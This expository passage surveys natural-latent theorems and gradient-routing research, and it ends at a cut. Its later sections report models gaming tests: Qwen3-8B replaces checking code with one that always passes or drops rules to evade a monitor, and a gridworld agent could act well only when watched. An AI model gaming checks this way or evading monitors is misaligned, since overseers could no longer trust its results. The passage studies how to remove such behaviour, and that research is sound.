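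Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the observables share. Redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. Species passes both tests in the flower field.

This version of redundancy is called deterministic. The 2023 post used a weaker, stochastic version:

I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε

Under the stochastic condition, someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other. Λ may still contain noise that can't be inferred from either observable. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a latent made up of a coin's bias and the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. The flips carry no information about the rain, so including it violates the deterministic condition but not the stochastic one.

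A latent that meets the deterministic condition always meets the stochastic one, because once X1 is known, X2 can't provide more information about Λ than remains unknown. It is much harder to determine whether a stochastic natural latent guarantees that a deterministic one exists.

### A worked table

The visual guide uses a ten-by-ten table of probabilities to show an exact natural latent. A four-by-four table works the same way. X1 and X2 each take a value from 1 to 4, with these joint probabilities:

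| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Before seeing anything, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about X2. Learning that X1 = 1 narrows X2 down to 1 or 2, which leaves 1 bit. The two variables therefore share 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The obvious candidate for a natural latent is the block the pair falls in, low or high. The table below compares it with some alternatives. Errors are in bits, and where an entry has two errors, the first is for X1 alone and the second for X2 alone.

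| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors | Stochastic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The block | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The value of X1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| The exact pair | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| The block and an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Only the block satisfies every condition. The constant leaves out the shared bit, and the exact pair includes details that the observables don't share. Shuffling the rows or columns would make the blocks hard to see but wouldn't change any of these numbers.

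A simple method finds the latent in an exact case like this, and its basis appears in the comments under the 2023 post. If a value of X1 and a value of X2 can occur together, they must lead to the same conclusion about Λ. Here, X1 = 1 can occur with X2 = 1 or 2, and those values of X2 can occur only with X1 = 1 or 2, so these four values form one group. The other values form the second group. The last step is to check mediation.

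The method depends on the zeros in the table. Suppose 1 per cent of the probability moves out of the two blocks and spreads evenly over the eight empty cells. Then any value of X1 can occur with any value of X2, so everything belongs to one group and the only exactly redundant latent is a constant. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* points out that 1 per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, and matches the two conditions to older ideas in information theory. Gács and Körner studied the largest variable that each of two observers can work out alone, and Wyner studied the smallest variable that makes two observables independent. An exact natural latent exists only when the two notions coincide.

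With the noise added, the table still has an approximate natural latent. Let Λ be the block that X1 falls in. X1 determines Λ completely, while X2 indicates the wrong block 1 per cent of the time, so H(Λ|X2) is about 0.08 bits. The mediation error is still zero, and the observables still share about 0.92 bits. Under a definition that allowed no error, this table would have no natural latent, although its structure is nearly the same as before.

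### The central theorem and its proof

Suppose M is any latent that mediates between X1 and X2, with error ε_M. Suppose Λ is a possibly different latent that is redundant, with errors ε₁ for X1 and ε₂ for X2. Then

H(Λ|M) ≤ ε_M + ε₁ + ε₂

If all three errors are zero, M determines Λ. In the 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell compared M to a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can only get from one to the other through the pipe, so anything present at both ends must have passed through it.

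The proof takes four steps:

1. The uncertainty about Λ that remains once M is known consists of a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would not: H(Λ|M) = I(Λ;X1|M) + H(Λ|M,X1).
2. The second part is at most ε₁, because H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε₁ and knowing M as well can't increase the average uncertainty.
3. For the first part, Λ and X2 together reveal at least as much about X1 as Λ does alone. So I(Λ;X1|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(Λ;X1|M,X2).
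4. The first term on the right is at most ε_M, by mediation. The second is at most H(Λ|X2), which is at most ε₂, because X1 can't reveal more about Λ than there is left to know.

Adding the pieces gives the result.

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams instead. Each arrow diagram represents a claim about which variables are independent, with an error in bits. They write "X determines Λ" as a diagram with X between two copies of Λ, whose error is exactly H(Λ|X). Their proof starts from the diagram in which M points to X1 and X2. They attach one copy of Λ to X1 and another to X2, which adds ε₁ and ε₂ to the error. Removing X1 and X2 then leaves M between two copies of Λ.

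### What one agent can guarantee about another

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) applies the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about the observables X1 and X2. Their latents may be completely different, but each agent's latent must mediate between X1 and X2. Alice wants to know that her latent is a function of Bob's without inspecting his model.

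If Alice's latent is natural, she can know that Bob's latent determines it. This follows from the theorem because her latent is redundant and his mediates. Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural and may contain much that Alice has never thought of.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X1 as his latent, which is allowed because someone who already knows X1 can't learn anything more about it from X2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

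It follows directly that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other one. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names. In the visual guide's example, Alice sorts plants into tulips and sunflowers. Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour, but his snarks match her tulips up to a small error.

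*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay from 2024, connects this with interpretability. Alice thinks a list of numbers came from repeated rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers using a large neural network with messy internals. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the die's bias, possibly along with other things. If the researcher finds activations that can be determined from either hundred alone, the die's bias must encode them, though they might cover only part of it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations with both properties are equivalent to the bias.

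The 2025 paper applies the same argument to scientific theories. Newtonian gravity survives as an approximation within general relativity, and scientists would like to know which of their current concepts will survive in the same way. Suppose a current concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and a later theory makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are connected. By the theorem, the current concept will be a function of the later theory's concepts.

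### Dice and coins

The standard example of an approximate natural latent is the bias of a die. If a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times, the first 500 rolls and the last 500 can serve as the two observables. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Each batch gives about the same estimate of the bias, so redundancy holds approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell calculated a similar example. Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before flipping, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The latent is the majority result of the first batch, which that batch determines exactly. The second batch nearly always gives the same majority, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty. A rough check confirms this figure. The majority is in doubt only when the bias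 is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit.

The coin's true bias is a mediator with no error, so it should nearly determine the majority under the theorem. The inequality above bounds the remaining uncertainty at 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell state a looser bound of 0.12 because they count the larger redundancy error twice, and they leave the better bound as an exercise. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem gives a useful answer without taking an infinite limit. The majority result is not a natural latent, because two batches of mostly heads share much more than that fact, such as whether heads came up 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

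The bias fits the definition of a natural latent less closely than the informal description of the die suggests. The first 1,000 coin flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the next 1,000 add about half a bit, which is the stochastic redundancy error. For a six-sided die, which has five independent frequencies to estimate, the error is about 2.5 bits. Longer batches don't reduce the error, because every doubling of the data adds about the same amount of information. But longer batches share more information, about 3.9 bits for batches of 1,000 coin flips and 8.9 bits for batches of a million. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent only in the sense that its error is small, and increasingly so with longer batches, compared with what the batches share.

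To satisfy the deterministic condition, an agent would also have to round the bias, since no finite batch determines an exact fraction. Coarse rounding makes the batches give the same rounded value but leaves some of their shared information unexplained, while fine rounding explains more of that information but can make the batches give different values. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this by saying that the rolls determine the bias "to reasonable precision".

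Replacing the unknown bias with the exact average of all the rolls doesn't work at all. Someone who knows that average and the first batch can calculate the exact average of the second batch, so the overall average gives much more information about the two batches together than about either alone. Wentworth and Lorell warned in the 2023 post that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from ignoring small uncertainties, such as the uncertainty in the average.

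### A case with no useful natural latent

If each batch is a single flip, no natural latent works well. With every bias equally likely at the start, the probabilities are:

| | Second flip heads | Second flip tails |
|---|---|---|
| First flip heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First flip tails | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The two flips share about 0.08 bits of information, because heads on the first suggests a coin biased towards heads. The bias explains all of this, but its stochastic redundancy error is about 0.20 bits, more than twice as much. If the first flip is used as the latent, someone who sees only the second is left with 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant has the smallest error of the three, 0.08 bits, even though it explains none of the shared information.

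Alice may still have a good concept of the coin's bias, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob has it too. He can predict the second flip from the first without that concept, by remembering that they match two times in three.

### From the 2023 post to the 2025 paper

The 2023 version of the theorem needed an extra assumption, and Wentworth and Lorell spent much of the next two years trying to remove it. The assumption was needed because the stochastic condition allows latents to contain noise. Suppose Bob's latent includes a random bit R, and Alice's latent is a bit recording whether R matches some bit B of the observables. Her latent alone reveals nothing about the observables, so it passes the redundancy test, but it reveals B when combined with R. Neither agent's model rules this out, because neither describes how the two latents are related.

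Wentworth and Lorell therefore assumed that the two latents are independent given the observables. Alice can always arrange this by discarding her latent and drawing a new value from the same distribution, using fresh randomness. But the guarantee then applies to the replacement, and it ensures only that Bob's latent captures everything hers reveals about the observables, not that his latent determines hers.

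A proof added to the 2023 post in June 2024 showed that two natural latents are approximately equivalent if the observables nearly determine both. A month later, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) assumed near-determinism from the start, which made the proofs much shorter and the error bounds better. It also made the extra assumption unnecessary, because a latent that the observables determine cannot contain private noise.

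Wentworth and Lorell nonetheless went back to the stochastic version for a March 2025 paper for the proceedings of ILIAD, an alignment conference. They knew that the deterministic version was cleaner, but worried that it would be too narrow to apply to the real world. The stochastic version again required the independence assumption. They later called the paper "mediocre" in the forum version of its successor, and complained of an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it. The September 2025 paper uses the deterministic version throughout.

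The new framework addresses the criticism about infinity. The natural latent theorem applies to two chunks of gas in a real box, or to two windows (Soares's example), and quantifies how much each imperfection weakens the result. For example, if one part of a system almost certainly stays fixed for a thousand steps while another is thoroughly scrambled, the fixed part should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the thousandth. This is the situation the Telephone Theorem described, but with a finite number of steps.

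Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of observables, so it works poorly when applied to 1,000 separate rolls of a die. They recommend combining the rolls into two batches.

Soares's question of whether the world contains such convenient summaries remains open. Wentworth and Lorell showed that two observables have an exact natural latent only if some quantity takes the same value in both and the observables are independent once that value is known. They expect this to be approximately true of temperature in a gas, since any sizeable chunk reveals the temperature and chaos destroys other connections between distant chunks. This is a physical argument about gases, not a general theorem. A reader who reviewed the 2023 post called it an open question which kinds of environments and agents lead to many natural latents.

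### The same predictions and the same pieces

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2. They can disagree about everything else and can have learned from different data. One commenter pointed out that an AI will learn from things people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem allows for this as long as the AI and people agree about some part of the world.

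Exact agreement between predictions is still a strong requirement, and a person and an AI will surely never meet it. In June 2024, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* examined the case where predictions agree only approximately. Suppose Bob thinks there is one chance in 2⁵⁰ that Alice's model is right, and otherwise relies on a very different model. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, Alice's predictions are then at most about 50 bits away from Bob's, which is small for a system that takes millions of bits to describe. Yet the natural latents in the two models can be completely different, so similar predictions don't guarantee similar concepts. Some readers thought this might be acceptable, since a brief but decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a subject.

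A later result partly addresses this problem. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), a latent that stays natural over a weighted average of several models, however the weights change, is approximately natural in each model. The post's example is a firm that averages several models of share prices. If "market conditions" passes this test, every model takes market conditions into account. If one model returned random prices, "market conditions" would fail. However, the test requires access to the mixture and its weights, and Alice doesn't have that kind of access to Bob.

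The theorem also assumes that the agents agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2, so the critics' earlier objection about the choice of variables still applies. Suppose X1 and X2 are two coins that always land the same way. They share 1 bit, and "how the coins landed" is a natural latent. If X1 is instead how the first coin landed and X2 is whether the second coin differs from it, the two variables together contain the same information as before. But X2 now never changes, so the variables share nothing and the natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, and Wentworth gave this answer to the critics in 2023. But the mathematics doesn't require this, and the theorem doesn't provide a way for an agent that receives a continuous stream of data to find the right division.

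Finally, Bob must have a latent that mediates. A system can predict the second flip from the first, as Bob did above, without using a separate variable to explain the connection. The raw observation X1 then counts as the mediator, and the conclusion that X1 determines Alice's concept is true but unhelpful.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but it doesn't restrict how Bob's mind represents his latent. The function that converts his latent into Alice's could be too complicated to compute, so the critics' objection about scrambled representations still applies. The reader who reviewed the 2023 post suggested that an AI with plenty of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete classification of kinds of tree. The classification determines whether something is a tree, so the theorem holds, but a researcher looking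 inside the AI for "tree" might not find it. The reviewer thought this was fine for communication but less so for interpretability.

It also doesn't show that minds will tend to use natural latents. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect it. A system with limited internal capacity should favour the smallest variable that connects its observations, and a system that has to cope with missing inputs should favour information it can recover from any of its inputs. A natural latent fits both descriptions. The main thing missing from the earlier theorems was an account of which minds would converge, and these reasons are plausible suggestions about that, but they remain informal.

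The theorem also doesn't cover laws that connect concepts. It treats Λ as one undivided variable, so it might identify the temperature and pressure of a gas as a natural latent without showing how the two depend on each other. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in the 2024 essay that natural latents are "a fairly low-level tool". They expected everyday concepts such as cars, trees, rolling and orangeness to require structures built from several latents. At the time, they were working on a simple model of clusters, with two sets of latents that are each natural once the other is known.

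Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a different theory that starts from many latents, one for each group of observables that the latent helps to explain. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the equivalence of two natural latents is a special case of an agreement theorem in condensation. But Eisenstat's guarantee about each individual latent is weaker, because one agent may need several related latents to reconstruct one of the other agent's latents.

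The theorem also doesn't give researchers a way to find natural latents in a neural network. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured in 2023 that if a natural latent exists, researchers can construct one by redrawing every observable at once, each from its distribution given all the others. The conjecture left open how large the error would be, and the construction requires the full probability distribution of the observables, which nobody has for photographs or text. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests searching for a latent that shares as much information as possible with each observable while keeping its own entropy low, which is probably easier to compute than the two conditions. But a variable found this way summarises the data, so a researcher would still need to find out which of a network's activations correspond to it, if any do.

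In the die example, that step was left to "an interpretability researcher" who happens to find the right activations. The researcher could then use the theorem to work out what the activations encode, provided the network's predictions match Alice's and her concept is natural over the same two observables.

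## Gradient routing, 2024–2026

Gradient routing confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network, which developers can later delete. Because developers choose the location in advance, interpretability researchers don't have to search the trained network for where it stored a concept. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues demonstrated the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Turner was a co-author, and the project was part of the MATS mentoring programme.

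### Masking the updates

Ordinary training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error. To find that direction, an algorithm called backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers and computes each weight's effect on it, called the gradient. Gradient routing changes this as follows:

1. Run the whole network on an example and compute the loss, as usual.
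2. Choose a mask according to the example's label. The mask gives each region of the network a number, usually 1 or 0.
3. Backpropagate, multiplying the gradient in each region by that region's number.
4. Update the weights. A region with a 0 learns nothing from this example.
5. After training, delete the region that holds the unwanted ability by setting its weights to zero. Researchers call this ablation.

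For region r and example z, the update is

Δθᵣ = −η · mᵣ(z) · ∂L(z)/∂θᵣ

where θᵣ stands for the region's weights, η is the step size, mᵣ(z) is the mask and L(z) is the loss. Cloud and colleagues define masks more generally, on the connections between steps of the computation. If v is any number that the network computes, its masked derivative D(v) is

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

where u runs over the numbers that depend directly on v, α(v,u) is the mask for that connection, and D is 1 for the loss itself. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. The masks affect only the backward pass, so every region still contributes to the output.

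Suppose a tiny network has two regions, A and B, and learns from text about cooking and virology. Each region has one weight for each subject, and the network's prediction on a subject is the sum of its two weights for that subject. The right answer is always 1, and all weights start at 0. With half the squared error as the loss, each training step raises the weights the mask leaves free to change by equal amounts, until their sum reaches 1.

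| Training | Cooking weights (A, B) | Virology weights (A, B) | Predictions after deleting B (cooking, virology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Virology updates only B | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | ½, 0 |
| Cooking updates only A, virology only B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The same, but half the virology examples lack a label and update both | 1, 0 | ⅓, ⅔ | 1, ⅓ |

In the second row, deleting B removes the network's knowledge of virology but also half its knowledge of cooking, because nothing stopped B from learning about cooking. The same problem occurs in real networks.

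### Digits, California and trees

The first experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it from that code. The images were handwritten digits, and the code had 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues let digits 0 to 4 update only the first half of the code, and digits 5 to 9 only the second half. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for digits 0 to 4. It drew nearly the same picture for every image of digits 0 to 4.

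This split also depended on a penalty that kept the values in the encoding small. Without it, the separate decoder did equally badly on both groups of digits. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 can reconstruct 0 to 4 just as well, so the researchers were separating digits that a network doesn't need to separate.

They next trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed the word "California" to a single number in the list of activations that each layer passes to the next. After training, the word most closely aligned with that number was "California", followed by words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Increasing this one number made the model write about California, whereas a steering vector normally changes every number in the list.

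The third experiment used a model with 28 million weights that writes children's stories. The researchers tried to make it forget stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which were 20 per cent of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed words typical of these stories to the new neurons. For the most typical words, the mask on the original neurons was as low as −0.75, so those neurons learned to predict the words less well. After training, the researchers deleted the new neurons and repaired some of the damage by briefly training the model on 64 other stories.

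The researchers compared gradient routing with data filtering, which trains a new model without the tree stories, and with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. When they labelled every tree story, filtering was the most robust. The routed model resisted retraining on 64 tree stories about as well as the RMU model did, after a correction for its poorer general performance. When some labels were missing, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than any other method, including filtering. Routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of routed data.

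Part of the routed model's higher loss seems to come from damaged language, so a higher loss does not always mean cleaner forgetting. Given a story opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently about a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread, while the routed model produced broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy."

The test on virology had a similar drawback. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology papers relevant to weapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. Most of this increase disappeared after 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and some retraining on two of the biology examples. The loss was still 0.182 higher than before on biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary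 text, which are rises in perplexity of about 20 and 3 per cent. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement reduced the biology figure only to 0.171, so the deletion had affected more than the model's predictions of those words.

### A diamond and a ghost

The last experiment was about the behaviour of an agent on a 5-by-5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one. The trainers want it to go to the diamond, but they can see which one it reached in only some episodes. The agent can tell in advance which squares they can check, so it could learn to go to the diamond only when they can check.

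The agent's policy had two small networks, called experts, and a third network that set the weight of each. When the trainers could see that the agent had reached the diamond, they trained only the diamond expert on that episode, and when they could see that it had reached the ghost, only the ghost expert. They also trained the third network to activate the matching expert. In unlabelled episodes, they trained all three networks in the ordinary way. After training, they steered the agent by relying on the diamond expert.

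This agent, trained with labels in 5 per cent of episodes, did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels, and it had some success even at 1 per cent. An agent trained with a penalty for visible visits to the ghost learned to avoid the ghost only when the trainers could check, and otherwise went to it if it was nearby. The environment is very simple, and the method works only if a policy still behaves coherently after losing one of its parts.

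### Absorption

Labels good enough for gradient routing could also be used to filter the training data. Cloud and colleagues argued that routing has an advantage over filtering because it also captures related data without labels, an effect they called absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the chosen region, those features also reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples. This leaves less error for training to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

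In the last row of the toy table, labelled virology examples train B alone, and unlabelled ones train A and B equally. B's progress reduces the error for both, so A ends up with only a third of the ability. Filtering would discard the labelled half, but the model would still learn virology completely from the other half.

Absorption can occur only if the chosen region helps process the unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues tested a rival design, DEMix, in which unlabelled examples bypass the expert for forbidden data. Deleting that expert removed the ability only when every tree story was labelled.

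### Selective Gradient Masking

The 2024 results left unclear how much gradient routing harms general performance and whether absorption happens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addressed both questions with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

The original method masked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients that reached earlier parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues let backpropagation finish normally and then zeroed the gradients of the weights they wanted to protect. They sorted the data into three groups:

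- Examples with a clear "forget" label update only the forget region.
- Examples with a clear "retain" label pass through the network with the forget region switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
- All other examples train the whole network.

To test the effect of missing labels, the team trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but this is a very small range of sizes.

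The team also looked for absorption directly by showing a trained model new examples without masks and measuring the gradients. Spanish text produced much stronger updates in the forget region than English text. In the rest of the network, the two languages produced updates of similar size. The first finding supports absorption, but the second supports it less than one would expect given how little Spanish leaked. Shilov and colleagues suggested that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

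They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled the articles, but articles on other subjects also contained some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance on each subject. A high number is good for biology and bad for other subjects, and a negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one.

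| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge while keeping more of the related sciences than the strict filter. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of 5 per cent of the training compute, or 6 per cent elsewhere in the paper. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained on other articles in place of those removed. The 2024 version of gradient routing was far less efficient. By the end of training, it had reached about the level that the weakly filtered model reached after 20 per cent of its training.

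The model treated with RMU relearned biology after 50 steps of retraining, a seventh of what the masked model needed. The masked model was slightly worse overall, which might have made it slower to relearn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was as poor as the masked model's. The masked model then resisted relearning about as well as the weakly filtered one, but it recovered biology faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow.

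In principle, a developer could give trusted users the same model with the forget region still in place. But the version in the table was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent. With looser masking, the penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after, somewhat lower than the penalty from filtering.

### Unlearning by distillation

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues including Cloud and Turner, describes a way to remove abilities without gradient routing. The researchers took a model that knew English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. A little retraining still brought its Korean back quickly. But a new, randomly initialised network trained on the same outputs learned Korean as slowly as the model that had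 never seen any. Two networks can therefore behave alike but differ in how easily they learn an ability, which supports the rationale for gradient routing that training on outputs alone doesn't control a network's internals.

It also suggests a different remedy. Developers can suppress an ability with an ordinary unlearning method and then train a fresh network to imitate the result, a process known as distillation. To save compute, Lee and colleagues started from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of a fresh one:

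θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α makes the removal more robust but requires more training to repair the network. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and with labels for only 0.01 per cent of the data.

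The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model from which the team tried to remove weapons-related knowledge. The method made that knowledge harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on a broad knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blamed the short repair phase, which used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original training.

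### Larger models in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Most of the team came from AE Studio, while Cloud and another researcher were at Anthropic. They gave each model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Developers could switch each module on or off for different users.

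When every document had a label, gradient routing did about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects, and it used a fifth of the compute in a five-model comparison. So did a simpler method, which trains an ordinary model on the general data and then adds a small LoRA adapter for each subject. Routing had a clear advantage when half the labels were missing. An ordinary model would need 60% of its training compute to match the routed model on the subjects that model should lack, and 85% to match the filtered or LoRA model. Routed modules also worked well together, while combining LoRA adapters made the model worse.

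Roland and colleagues trained each of their largest models only once and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They had not tried the method in production or at the scale of leading models, and thought developers might prefer to avoid the extra complexity.

### Routing reward hacks

In October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the study of behaviour, using much larger models than the gridworld agent. Cloud and Turner advised the project, which addressed reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects may just teach the model to use different ones.

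The team added two small sets of weights, called adapters, to an existing model and froze the rest. Attempts that the monitor flagged trained only the "forget" adapter, while all other attempts trained both. The monitor never changed the reward, so fooling it could not raise the model's reward. After training, the team deleted the forget adapter.

They tried this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in an arithmetic game where the model also returns the code that checks its answer. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes or by removing one of the rules, and the monitor caught only the first method. When flagged attempts were penalised, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule in about 26 per cent of its attempts, which a developer relying on the monitor would have missed.

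With routing, the model replaced the check in up to 38 per cent of attempts during training. Deleting the forget adapter almost eliminated every kind of cheating, and when cheating was impossible, the model solved 16 percentage points more problems than before training. A model trained with two adapters but no routing still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after one adapter was deleted, so having an adapter to delete was not enough without routing.

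Absorption does not explain this result. The model had found one effective way to cheat and never started using the others, so there was little undetected cheating to absorb. In some of the team's smaller tests, undetected cheating did continue throughout training, and deleting the adapter still removed it. Absorption may have helped in those tests, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it weak. In exploratory tests, they did not find the strong separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

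They also trained a model with 32 billion weights on records of other models doing coding tasks, and half of the records contained cheating. When prompted to cheat, the routed model never did, while a model trained only on honest records cheated about 30 per cent of the time. Without that prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks, and routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

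### Knowledge, behaviour and values

Shard theorists hoped to control which values form in a network by choosing its rewards and training situations. Gradient routing also lets trainers choose which part of the network learns from each piece of data. The gridworld agent resembles a formula that a reader once wrote for shard theory, in that a network weighs each expert's output according to the situation. But Cloud and colleagues built that structure themselves, and routing would work just as well on a network without shards, so the agent's success is not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

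Most of the experiments removed knowledge, which is different from shaping values. A model that knows no virology can't help anyone make a virus, whatever its goals are. Ward and colleagues came closer to shaping values, because they prevented a tendency to cheat from growing. Their model cheated by replacing a check with one that always passes, which takes little skill and which it already did in 2 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning began. The forget adapter's effect sometimes carried over to other kinds of cheating in other environments.

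A value in Turner's sense would also influence an agent's plans in unfamiliar situations and, in his diamond story, lead the agent to protect that value from further training. None of these experiments tested for either effect. The gridworld agent learned to reach diamonds, but the researchers tested it only in more grids of the same kind.

Routing also leaves open what exactly the network will learn from the examples, a question Soares raised about the diamond plan. Trainers choose the labels, but the network's own concepts determine which unlabelled cases count as similar. Oregon and Texas went with California, for example, although nobody chose that grouping. Ward and colleagues warn that their method fails when what the forget adapter learns from detected cheating doesn't extend to cheating the monitor misses.

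## A theorem announced, refuted and proved by machine, 2025–2026

By early 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had two definitions of a natural latent, one stochastic and one deterministic, and would have preferred a single one. The deterministic definition was cleaner, and they conjectured that whenever two observables have a stochastic natural latent with small errors, those observables also have a deterministic one with errors about as small. If so, they could drop the stochastic definition without losing generality.

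### The bounty

In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof. The case with no errors is easy because a stochastic natural latent is then the label of the block that the observables fall in, possibly with added noise, and removing any noise leaves a deterministic natural latent.

With small errors, the latent may not be clearly separable from its noise. For example, rounding a coin's bias more coarsely improves redundancy but worsens mediation. The conjecture is that a good compromise exists for every pair of observables, whatever their distribution.

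Wentworth and Lorell said errors two or three times as large would be fine. The bound had to shrink to zero along with the stochastic errors and also hold when those errors were large. They would also consider paying part of the money for a sufficiently damaging counterexample.

### The August 2025 proof

Nobody claimed the bounty. On 22 August, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). The problem had held up most of their other work for four months. Their stated result was that if the stochastic errors are at most ε, some deterministic natural latent has errors of at most about 9ε.

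One reader summarised the result with an example about a bathroom. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether your skin has goosebumps. Once you know the temperature, the mirror tells you almost nothing more about your skin. Once you have seen the mirror, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. The temperature is therefore an approximate stochastic natural latent, although seeing the mirror doesn't tell you exactly what it is. For this example, the proof went as follows:

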